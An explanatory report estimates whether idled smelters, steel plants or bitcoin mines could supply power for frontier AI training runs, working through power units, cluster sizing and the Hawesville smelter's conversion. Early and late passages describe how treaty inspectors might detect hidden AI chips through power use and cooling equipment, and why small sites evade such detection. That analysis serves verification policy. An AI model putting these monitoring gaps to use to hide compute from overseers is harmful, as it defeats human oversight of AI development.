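# Could an idled smelter, steel plant or bitcoin campus power a frontier AI training run?

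## What a site's megawatts measure

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Few places on a power grid can supply enough electricity to run them all at once. Aluminium smelters, steel plants that melt scrap with electric arcs and, more recently, large bitcoin mines have some of the biggest grid connections of any single customer. A modern smelter uses more power than a city the size of Boston (Home, 2026, *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*). Several of these plants have stopped producing, but their lines and substations are often still there. Which of them already have enough power for a leading training run, the one that uses the most computation at a given date?

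Developers ask whether idled industrial sites could power AI training for commercial reasons. Century Aluminum has sold its closed smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, to TeraWulf, a digital infrastructure company. Home attributes the sale to technology companies' willingness to pay more for long-term power than a smelter can.

The answer also matters to people who would monitor or limit the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training above a set amount of computation and move AI chips into monitored facilities. It proposes searching for chips that a state has not declared by looking for unusually high power use. Large transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images, but aluminium smelters and desalination plants have them too. The draft therefore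 suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre.

Utility records have the same problem. A data centre appears in them as a high load that hardly changes between day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the size of a load cannot by itself identify an AI site. It cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW a mine, although the largest reach 500 MW, so a search limited to sites big enough to host a leading run has far fewer candidates than a search for any suspicious load.

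A conversion would also leave traces unrelated to power lines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation identifies AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations. A smelter already has a substation but lacks the chillers, which are hard to hide.

### Power, energy and supply

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of energy use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used at that rate in one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, which is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

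Average load is the energy a site uses over some period divided by the hours in it. Peak load is the most the site draws at any moment. Engineers call the ratio of average to peak the load factor. Production statistics usually show only the average. A grid connection has to carry the peak, so the peak determines what else could run on the same connection.

Connection capacity is the most power that a site's lines and substation can deliver, whether or not anyone has agreed to supply it. Contracted supply is what a utility or market has agreed to deliver. It is firm if the supplier must always deliver it, and interruptible if the supplier may cut it. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's 2013 *Order*, the Hawesville smelter needed 482 MW of firm power. The regional grid operator had found that it could guarantee only 338 MW unless the coal-fired power station next door stayed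 available. Without that station, any supply above 338 MW would be interruptible. If smelting stopped, a standby contract would have provided up to 10 MW for security, maintenance and safety. A table could therefore list the site at 482, 338 or 10 MW, depending on whether it reports the smelter's demand, the guaranteed supply or the standby supply.

A data centre's megawatt figure can also mean two things: IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is the peak power of the whole data centre, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power. Operators normally report PUE as an average over a period (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but Epoch AI uses a peak value because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Its defaults are 1.2 for hyperscalers (very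 large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

IT power includes more than the AI chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 W, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 of them need about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. The other 600 W or so goes to the rest of the server. For newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, then by 1.14 for switches and other IT equipment, and then by 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, so about 41% of the facility's power reaches the AI chips.

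All of these are capacities. Actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity at the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, partly because of idle time.

### Why the three kinds of site draw power differently

An aluminium smelter draws steady power because its cells must stay hot. In the Hall-Héroult process, the standard way to make primary aluminium, a direct current separates liquid metal from alumina dissolved in molten cryolite. The cells are connected in series in a potline, so the same current, typically 300,000 to 500,000 amperes, runs through and heats them all. *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the safe range as roughly 950–970 °C, and only 5–15 °C above the point where the electrolyte starts to solidify. One frozen cell can shut down a whole potline, and a restart then costs tens of millions of dollars.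 Early field tests by the producer Alcoa found that the load could vary by 2–4%, and later industrial work suggests that cuts in current of 10–30% are physically possible, though hard to manage reliably. *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (2025) describes cases in which poor heat control left frozen cryolite on the cell bottoms. In the *Direct Testimony* of Morrow, Byrne and Early (2013), Sean Byrne, who managed the Hawesville smelter, said a complete stop could last no more than three hours before the metal hardened, and Century put the cost of a restart at nearly $100 million. Byrne was asking a regulator to approve a cheaper power deal, which gave him a strong reason to stress the danger, but the engineering literature supports his general point.

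An electric arc furnace works in batches. Workers charge it with scrap, melt the scrap, remove the slag and tap the liquid steel. *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simplifies this cycle to two power levels, a high one for melting and a low one for everything else. To start melting, the operator lowers an electrode until an arc forms, and power climbs within a few seconds, as *Demand Response Method Considering Multiple Types of Flexible Loads in Industrial Parks* (2022) describes. Even during melting, the arc's length changes within milliseconds, and according to *STATCOM-Based Flicker Mitigation in Electric Arc Furnace Systems* (2026) the resulting voltage swings are strong enough to make lamps flicker visibly. A steel plant therefore needs a connection sized for its melting peak, and its annual electricity use is a poor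 guide to that size.

A bitcoin mine can switch off at will because stopping damages nothing. Its many small computers independently guess numbers in a competition for new coins and fees, so the owner loses only the revenue from the hours they are off. Owners therefore run the machines when mining revenue covers the price of electricity. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (2026) found that miners in Texas cut their load as wholesale prices rose and when they risked higher transmission charges, which depend on use at times of peak demand. They cut less when hashprice, the revenue from a unit of mining computation, was high. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, assumed in its March 2025 assessment that mines fall to about 5% of their maximum load once power costs more than $80.26 per MWh, according to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining*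 (2025). Miners can also earn money by standing ready to stop. In one Texas reserve programme, described in *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022), relays cut the load automatically if the grid's frequency drops, or the operator cuts it by hand at ten minutes' notice.

AI training resembles the smelter most closely. Training clusters often run near their peak power for long periods, according to Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026). They have no molten metal to freeze in a power cut, but their chips are expensive to leave idle. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. A bitcoin mine with a large interruptible supply might therefore need a new contract or its own generators before a developer would put a frontier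 training run there, even if the lines and transformers are adequate.

### From tonnes to IT power

Smelter owners publish tonnes more readily than megawatts. One conversion gets from the first to the second:

Smelter load in MW = annual tonnes × MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760

A second gives the computing equipment that the same power could support:

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

Hawesville is a good test of the first, because its actual load is on record. Home gives its capacity as 252,000 tonnes a year. Bell, in *From smelters to servers*, puts energy use at roughly 15–16 MWh per tonne there and at the New Madrid smelter in Missouri. Multiplying the two and dividing by the hours in a year gives an average load of about 430–460 MW. The Kentucky Public Service Commission recorded 482 MW at a 98% load factor, or about 472 MW on average. The formula's estimate is therefore 3–9% low.

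Part of the gap may come from how smelting power is defined. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* counts the alternating-current power used for smelting, including losses in the rectifiers (which turn alternating current into direct current) and normal auxiliaries such as pollution control. It excludes casting and the plants that make carbon anodes. Hawesville made its own anodes, according to Century Aluminum's *Form 10-K* for 2021, so if Bell's figure follows the Institute's definition, it leaves out some of the site's load. The error hardly matters for sorting plants into rough classes, but the formula will tend to understate the connection for a smelter with its own anode plant.

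A worse mistake is to estimate a site's megawatts from the smelter's actual output rather than its capacity. Hawesville produced 172,000 tonnes in 2021 against a capacity of about 250,000. Using actual output gives an average load of 295–314 MW, which may be about right for that year but is well below what the connection could carry.

The second conversion turns 430–460 MW of facility power into about 310–330 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 360–380 MW at 1.2. The choice of PUE therefore changes the result more than the uncertainty about the smelter's efficiency does. For comparison, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, or about 1,240 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI adds that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of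 the time, and that one data centre does not necessarily correspond to one training run.

### What "idled" can mean

An idled plant is one that is not producing. Idled plants vary widely in condition, and this matters a good deal to anyone who wants a site for its electricity.

At a curtailed plant, the owner has switched off some or all of the potlines but may restart them. Century curtailed about 60% of Hawesville's capacity in late 2015 and began bringing it back in 2018, according to its *Form 10-K*. The lines, substation, transformers and rectifiers normally stay in place. But if only some potlines are off, the others still use their share of the connection.

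Care and maintenance is a more complete shutdown, in which the whole plant has stopped producing and a small crew preserves the equipment in case of a restart. The substation usually stays live to power lighting, pumps and security, while the heavy electrical equipment sits unused. Hawesville's 10 MW standby contract gives a rough idea of how much power this takes. The old supply contract may well have lapsed or been reduced, so a buyer may get the physical grid connection but no guaranteed power.

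Permanent closure means the owner has given up on making metal there. Transmission lines and the main substation often survive for years, particularly if a utility owns them, but the plant's owner may sell or scrap the transformers and rectifiers inside. A data centre would have little use for the rectifiers because it takes alternating current from the grid. Bell describes two closed Alcoa smelters, Intalco in Washington State and Massena East in New York, as still connected to the grid.

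Demolition removes the potlines and their electrical equipment. A substation at the edge of the property may remain, or only the route of the old power line, and the grid operator may have since promised the capacity to someone else. Alcoa's smelter at Badin, North Carolina, stopped smelting in 2007, closed in 2010 and had been demolished by 2012.

Owners do not always know which of these states a plant is in. Century expected its 2022 suspension of Hawesville to last less than a year, but the smelter never reopened. New Madrid has stood idle since January 2024, and by February 2026 its owner, Magnitude 7 Metals, had not indicated what it planned to do with the plant, as Home reported.

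## How much power a leading training run draws

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. Less than two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a Memphis data centre with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, about 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Both power figures come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that two Epoch AI researchers prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit energy research body. Peak power for the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018, and *Scaling Intelligence* forecasts that a single run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

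The 150 MW covers the whole facility, including cooling. At a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, that leaves 107–125 MW for IT equipment, a little below the 130 MW that Scher and Thiergart estimated for 100,000 H100s, the minimum number of chips xAI used. EPRI also gives 150 MW for Grok 4, xAI's next model, but that figure is less certain because Colossus had doubled to 200,000 chips and 300 MW by May 2025, and EPRI could not establish how many of them were running when xAI trained Grok 4.

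The forecast starts from a trend line, not from Grok 3. Epoch AI's researchers fitted the line to models that ranked among the five largest by computation, then raised it to represent each year's biggest run instead of a typical large one. Even so, it reaches only about 80 MW at the start of 2025, roughly half of what Colossus had. Growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year for five years, 80 MW becomes 4.1–16.4 GW, which is EPRI's range of 4–16 GW for 2030. Starting from 150 MW, the same growth rates would give 1.6–3.7 GW for the beginning of 2028, well above the published 1–2 GW.

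### Compute, efficiency and duration

EPRI explains the growth in power with three quantities. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, hardware efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy, and duration is how long the run lasts. More operations require more chips. Better chips do the same work with less power, and a longer run spreads the work over more days, so a smaller cluster can finish it. In terms of annual growth:

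Power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Leading AI chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, and training runs have lengthened by about 26% a year. Dividing 4 by 1.4 and then by 1.26 suggests that power draw has grown by a factor of about 2.27 a year, close to the 2.2 that EPRI found by looking at power directly.

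Developers keep adding compute because models improve predictably with more of it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In its forecast, EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. EPRI also says growth must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s, because hardware costs roughly double each year.

The forecast assumes that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year. The lower figure averages the 40% trend for nine widely used AI chips with a 26% trend for a broader set of 47. The higher figure also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers during training. In theory, a chip can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second for the same power. The gain may be smaller in practice, because 8-bit numbers are less precise and can make training less effective.

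EPRI expects the duration of training runs to grow more slowly than in the past. Many recent runs lasted close to 100 days. GPT-4 reportedly took 90–100 days and Grok 3 perhaps 120. Earlier work that EPRI cites found that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be pointless, since a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Commercial pressure makes the practical limit much shorter. EPRI therefore assumes durations will grow by only 10–20% a year, which would bring them to about 200 days by 2030.

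If runs cannot get much longer, the same growth in compute requires bigger clusters, so the forecast's median growth in power, 2.6 times a year, is higher than the historical 2.2. But developers who can no longer lengthen their runs might accept slower growth in compute instead. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If growth does slow, the historical rate is the better guide to power, and EPRI includes it as a more conservative forecast.

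Release dates are an imprecise guide to when a model was trained. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, roughly seven months before its release. A model released in 2026 may therefore have trained on a cluster that was already running in 2025.

### Estimates for 2026, 2027 and 2028

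One analyst who follows AI hardware has inferred IT power of 300 MW for the largest models of 2026, 1 GW for those of 2027 and 3 GW for those of 2028. The companies concerned have not published the numbers behind these inferences.

The analyst estimates all the computing power that a leading company controls, then guesses how much of it goes to the largest run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Based on supply contracts, growth trends and remarks in interviews, the analyst puts the company's total at 1–2 GW at the end of 2025, 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 10 GW at the end of 2027. The analyst assumes that the largest run gets 15–33% of the total and that the resulting model comes out the following year.

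For 2026 models, 300 MW would run about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. To convert power into compute, the analyst assumes that pretraining lasts three months, that the cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed (40% utilisation), and that the model trains in FP8, an 8-bit number format. None of these assumptions changes how much power the site needs. A six-month run would use twice the energy and perform twice the operations, but it would need the same grid connection.

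The estimates rise faster than EPRI's. They grow 3.3 times in a year, from 300 MW to 1 GW, and then triple to 3 GW, whereas EPRI's upper rate is 2.9. The 3 GW estimate for 2028 also exceeds the capacity of any single site now under way, so a run that size would have to be spread over more than one campus. Epoch AI projects that the largest of these sites, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, will have about 2,263 MW of IT power when it is complete in 2028.

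### From a gigawatt to a number of operations

A site owner wants to know how many megawatts a run needs, while a developer or regulator may care more about how much training a given number of megawatts can support. Converting between power and training depends on the chips used.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a common system for training in 2026. Each rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used kind of AI chip), and each GPU contains two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A rack draws perhaps 140–180 kW, and networking equipment adds about 10%. For 1 GW of IT power, the calculation goes as follows:

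1. Dividing 1 GW by 154–198 kW per rack gives about 5,050–6,500 racks.
2. At 144 dies a rack, they contain about 730,000–930,000 compute dies.
3. Each die can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so together they can perform 1.8–2.3 × 10²¹.
4. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is 5.7–7.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

A gigawatt therefore supports a run of roughly 6 × 10²⁷ operations, about 12 times the compute of Grok 4. Grok 4 was the largest known run in mid-2026, when Epoch AI estimated its compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used only 16-bit numbers would get about half as many operations from the same equipment.

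Two independent calculations give similar results. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10 GW cluster with about 51,000 of these racks, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. At the same rate, a 1 GW cluster could perform 5 × 10²⁷ in that time. This result is slightly lower mainly because the paper assumes 30% utilisation.

The other check comes from an existing cluster. A filing by the owner of Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first Memphis site, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the site's first cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone and estimates 239 MW of IT power including networking. That is 2.17 kW per GPU, or about 460,000 GPUs and 920,000 dies per gigawatt, near the top of the range above. This ratio is better for sizing other GB200 clusters because it is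 based on a company's filing about real equipment.

### GPT-6 Astra, the newest disclosure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. Brockman told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

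At 2.17 kW each, 100,000 GB200s need about 217 MW of IT power, or 260–304 MW of facility power depending on the PUE. OpenAI gave only a lower bound, so the true figure could be higher. About 138,000 GPUs would draw 300 MW of IT power, so the disclosure is compatible with the estimate for 2026 models but does not confirm it. Anthropic or Google may have done a larger run without announcing its size.

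PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as describing about 100,000 or more "Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which is fairly clearly the GB200 family. The article's text takes this to mean 100,000 server racks, which cannot be right because that many would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need over 15 GW, about as much as all 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database combined.

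If the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 100,000 GPUs would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, three times as many as Grok 4's run. A different run length or number format could easily change that total by a factor of two. The power estimate is more certain because it depends only on the number and type of chips.

Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. At the same ratio they would need about 870 MW, so a later run that used all of them would come close to the 1 GW estimated for 2027. However, OpenAI could divide the GPUs among many jobs.

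### Campuses and the runs inside them

News reports tend to compare sites by the size of the whole campus, and the largest campuses are several times bigger than the runs described so far. The table below lists the five largest as Epoch AI ranked them on 30 November 2026. Colossus 2 has overtaken New Carlisle since Epoch AI's chart from early that month. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, used as a unit to compare different kinds of chip.

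| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

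All five have more than twice the power estimated for a leading 2026 run, and two have more than a gigawatt. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing, because Amazon's Trainium 2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. A site's power is a reasonable guide to what it can train, but comparing American campuses by power alone can be off by more than half.

A campus rarely devotes all its power to one run. The Astra run, at its minimum of 217 MW, would have taken about a quarter of Abilene's November capacity. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, shared it in August 2026 with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming software. SpaceXAI also built the site in stages, and Epoch AI estimates that its IT power rose from 239 MW in October 2025 to 490 MW the following April and 946 MW in June. The first two stages were separate clusters of about 110,000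 processors each, which is near the minimum size of the Astra run.

Companies have reasons to divide a campus among several uses. They need computing to train models, run experiments and serve users, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the industry's power was split roughly equally among the three. Developers may also overbuild on purpose to keep the option of a very large run, according to EPRI. Amazon and Anthropic's Indiana campus will reportedly be able to support one massive run, but Amazon can use it for other work if training on that scale proves unnecessary.

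An old smelter therefore doesn't need as much power as Colossus 2 to support a leading run. A site with a quarter of that campus's power might have enough, if its owner could give nearly all of it to one job.

### Do the best models still need giant clusters?

Some people doubt that the power of the largest run still matters much. Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that very large training clusters have become optional. He used to work on such clusters at Microsoft and is now at VAST, a data storage company. He describes the talk the piece is based on as a mixture of fact, extrapolation and editorial comment.

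Lockwood's main evidence is GPT-4.5. Microsoft built OpenAI an enormous supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Customers paid 15 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as they did for OpenAI's standard model. Lockwood infers that each copy needed around 120 GPUs to run, compared with eight for the standard model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 within five months. Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, had impressed people far more. Lockwood thinks OpenAI probably trained it on a smaller, older machine.

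He also describes large runs as unpleasant, because they tend to use the first chips off the production line, which fail in ways nobody has seen before, and specialists have to monitor them day and night. In the data he examined from a couple of dozen production runs, developers seemed to prefer moderately sized models that took hours or days to train. He thinks companies are still finishing the giant clusters they planned when GPT-4 was new mainly because of sunk costs.

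Lockwood reports that Microsoft AI more recently trained MAI-Base-1, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 8,192 GB200 GPUs at one site. At 2.17 kW each, the GPUs need about 18 MW of IT power, or as much as 23 MW given the uncertainty about rack power. GPT-4 needed a similar amount, about 16–18 MW of IT power, since EPRI's 22 MW figure for that model includes cooling. MAI-Base-1's main pretraining stage processed 30 trillion tokens in about 510 hours, or three weeks. The model uses only 35 billion of its parameters for each token, so a standard approximation (six operations per active parameter per token) gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, around one-eightieth of Grok 4's compute. The largest job in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, used only 4,864 GPUs, most of them to generate the model's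 attempts.

MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, is good but does not lead the field. Microsoft AI (2026) describes it as competitive with Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic's middle tier. A developer with good methods can therefore get close to the frontier with 18 MW, though this doesn't establish that 18 MW would have been enough for Astra.

Astra is the strongest reason to doubt Lockwood's conclusion. OpenAI released it about four months after he published his talk, and its largest run produced a model much better than its previous ones. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pretraining is the stage where Lockwood thought further scaling was no longer worthwhile. OpenAI has an interest in justifying its spending, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the larger run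 from that of better methods. But OpenAI would be unlikely to have done its largest run yet if it had learned to avoid giant runs.

Epoch AI had expected this. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* accepts that OpenAI's final training runs shrank for a time. It says this happened because OpenAI was under strong pressure to release something quickly and had found a way to improve its models with less compute in the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the runs to grow again once OpenAI learned how to use more compute in those stages. Spending on experiments kept rising, so OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

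Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar explanation. Companies were using their computing to find out which training methods worked before committing to an expensive run. The article also offers some support for Lockwood, because Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Scale seems to be a poor investment without good methods, but it could still be a very good one with them.

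Lockwood also observes that training divides well among chips, so a job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs can finish in about three days on 100,000. The number of operations and the cost stay about the same, but with GB200s the power would rise from about 22 MW to 217 MW. Developers who dislike long runs may therefore want more power at one site even if their models stop growing.

His objection does weaken any assumption that sites below the thresholds are harmless or useless. A site with 25 MW of IT power could have trained MAI-Base-1, and industrial connections of that size are far more common than the ones compared here. The gap in power draw between leading runs and merely good ones is a serious problem for anyone trying to find or limit advanced training by its power use.

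### A lower bar for Chinese developers

A leading Chinese run would probably be smaller than a leading American one, because the largest known Chinese sites have much less computing power. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expected another building to raise the campus's IT power to 216 MW in December, and a further one to raise it to 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using it.

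Either campus, if used entirely for one run, would provide about as much computing as the 100,000 H100s that trained Grok 3. Chinese developers limited to one of these sites are therefore roughly at the level of early 2025 in computing. They are less far behind in power, because Huawei's Ascend chips need more electricity for the same work. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. A 150 MW site would have about 71,000 H100-equivalents with equipment like Horinger's, or about 178,000 with equipment like that at Colossus 2.

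For a leading Chinese developer in 2026, 150 MW is a more realistic benchmark than 300 MW, and the real figure could be far lower. EPRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took only around 3 MW. But power demand is likely to rise soon. Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab campus will reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, and Baxtel, a data centre directory, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai may already operate part of a 1 GW site with domestic chips.

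### Three thresholds

The site comparisons below use 150, 300 and 1,000 MW of IT power to represent the estimated leading training runs of 2025, 2026 and 2027. The table converts each figure into facility power, which can be compared with a site's grid connection, and into the number of GB200 GPUs it could support at Colossus 2's ratio of power to GPUs.

| IT power | Estimated leading run of | Facility power at PUE 1.2 | Facility power at PUE 1.4 | GB200 GPUs |
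|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 MW | 2025 | 180 MW | 210 MW | 69,000 |
| 300 MW | 2026 | 360 MW | 420 MW | 138,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 2027 | 1,200 MW | 1,400 MW | 460,000 |

All three are on the strict side. Grok 3's 150 MW was facility power, so its IT power was probably nearer 107–125 MW. At EPRI's growth rates of 2.2–2.9 times a year, that becomes 236–363 MW of IT power in 2026, with 300 MW near the middle. Astra's known minimum of 217 MW is below this range. For 2027, the same rates give about 520–1,050 MW, so a gigawatt is close to the top.

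There is still some reason to keep the 2027 figure high. OpenAI plans 400,000 GPUs, and EPRI notes that Anthropic predicted in 2025 that leading runs would need 5,000 MW by 2027, across a network of sites. If that prediction is right, even 1,000 MW will be far too low.

The same amount of power also supports more training as chips improve. A 150 MW site filled with GB200s would have about 174,000 H100-equivalents, so it could repeat Grok 3's training in little more than half the time. Sites that pass only the lowest threshold have fallen behind the leading runs, but they can still do more training than the leading run of early 2025 did.

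Some borderline cases will depend on the choice of PUE. A 400 MW connection supports 333 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, which passes the middle threshold, but only 286 MW at 1.4, which does not.

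## Hawesville, Kentucky: a 482 MW smelter leased for AI

Century Aluminum's Hawesville smelter had a 482 MW supply, which would support about 402 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 or 344 MW at 1.4. Both figures exceed the 300 MW threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has leased the data centre that will replace the smelter.

Hawesville is also the best-documented smelter conversion, because the local utilities are cooperatives that had to file their power contract with the state. In August 2026 Kentucky's governor ordered data centre developers to show that their projects would not raise other customers' bills. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026) is the developer's response. Its attachments are the contract, sworn answers to questions from the regulator and the state's attorney general, and slides from a public meeting.

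### From closure to lease

Century shut the smelter in 2022 after 53 years, and more than 600 people lost their jobs. The transmission lines stayed in place but were mostly unused, and Big Rivers Electric Corporation, the cooperative that owns them, lost about $40 million in transmission charges over the next four years.

TeraWulf bought the site on 2 February 2026. The company had started as a bitcoin miner and was already converting a former coal power station in New York State into an AI campus. Three weeks later, it described a data centre of up to 480 MW at a meeting of about 200 people in the local elementary school. On 20 March it signed an electric service agreement with Big Rivers and Kenergy, a smaller cooperative that has the exclusive right to sell power to customers in the area.

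The agreement needed the state regulator's approval, and Big Rivers filed it on 14 April (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026, Case No. 2026-00115). On 12 May the Commission suspended it for up to five months to investigate whether its terms were reasonable. TeraWulf asked for a faster review. On 6 July, before the Commission had ruled, TeraWulf (2026) announced that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease for about 401 MW of "critical IT load", the developer's term for IT power. TeraWulf expects the lease to bring in about $19 billion.

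The Commission approved the agreement on 21 August. It found the rates "fair, just and reasonable" and the protections for other customers adequate (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). Local residents had objected at a public meeting in July, mostly over electricity bills and the environment. One of them, Gary Elder, had worked at the smelter for 40 years. He later told Niemeyer that the data centre "might not be a bad thing" for tax revenue, but that residents had so far heard only about the benefits.

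An attorney from an environmental legal group warned that ordinary customers might pay for regional transmission built to serve the data centre. The agreement only partly addresses this concern, because it requires TeraWulf to pay every cost that the cooperatives can attribute to its service, but spending elsewhere on the regional grid may be hard to attribute to any single customer.

In July TeraWulf expected the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the full 401 MW by early 2028. In November it signed a construction contract with Fluor, an American engineering company, for three data centre buildings. Fluor is due to hand them over in stages between the end of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The schedule may therefore have slipped a little since July.

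### What the old connection supplies

Five 161-kilovolt circuits still run to the site. Under the agreement, Big Rivers must deliver up to 482 MW through them, the same amount as the smelter used. The agreement deems the existing lines, meters and control equipment sufficient for that load. If the data centre needs new or upgraded equipment, TeraWulf must deposit the estimated cost in advance and later pay any amount above the estimate.

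TeraWulf is demolishing the smelter, cleaning up the land and putting up new buildings. The main things it gains from the site's past are the electrical connection, the industrial zoning and a local workforce used to heavy industry.

The right to use the lines did not pass automatically with the land. The agreement takes effect only once Century has transferred its transmission rights or Big Rivers has obtained equivalent ones. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and the wholesale power market across much of the central United States, must approve operation at the full 482 MW. The Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to rural cooperatives, must also approve the agreement, unless all parties waive this requirement. The Commission's order met one of several conditions. If the others remain unmet on 20 September 2027, 18 months after the signing,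 any party may withdraw.

In 2013 the Commission recorded a 338 MW limit on guaranteed supply. Century later signed two related agreements, one on cutting its load and one on protective relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when something goes wrong on the grid. TeraWulf must also take over both agreements or sign similar ones. The new contract contains no such limit on guaranteed supply. If the 338 MW limit did apply, the guaranteed supply would support only about 280 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, just short of the middle threshold.

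### What TeraWulf still has to buy

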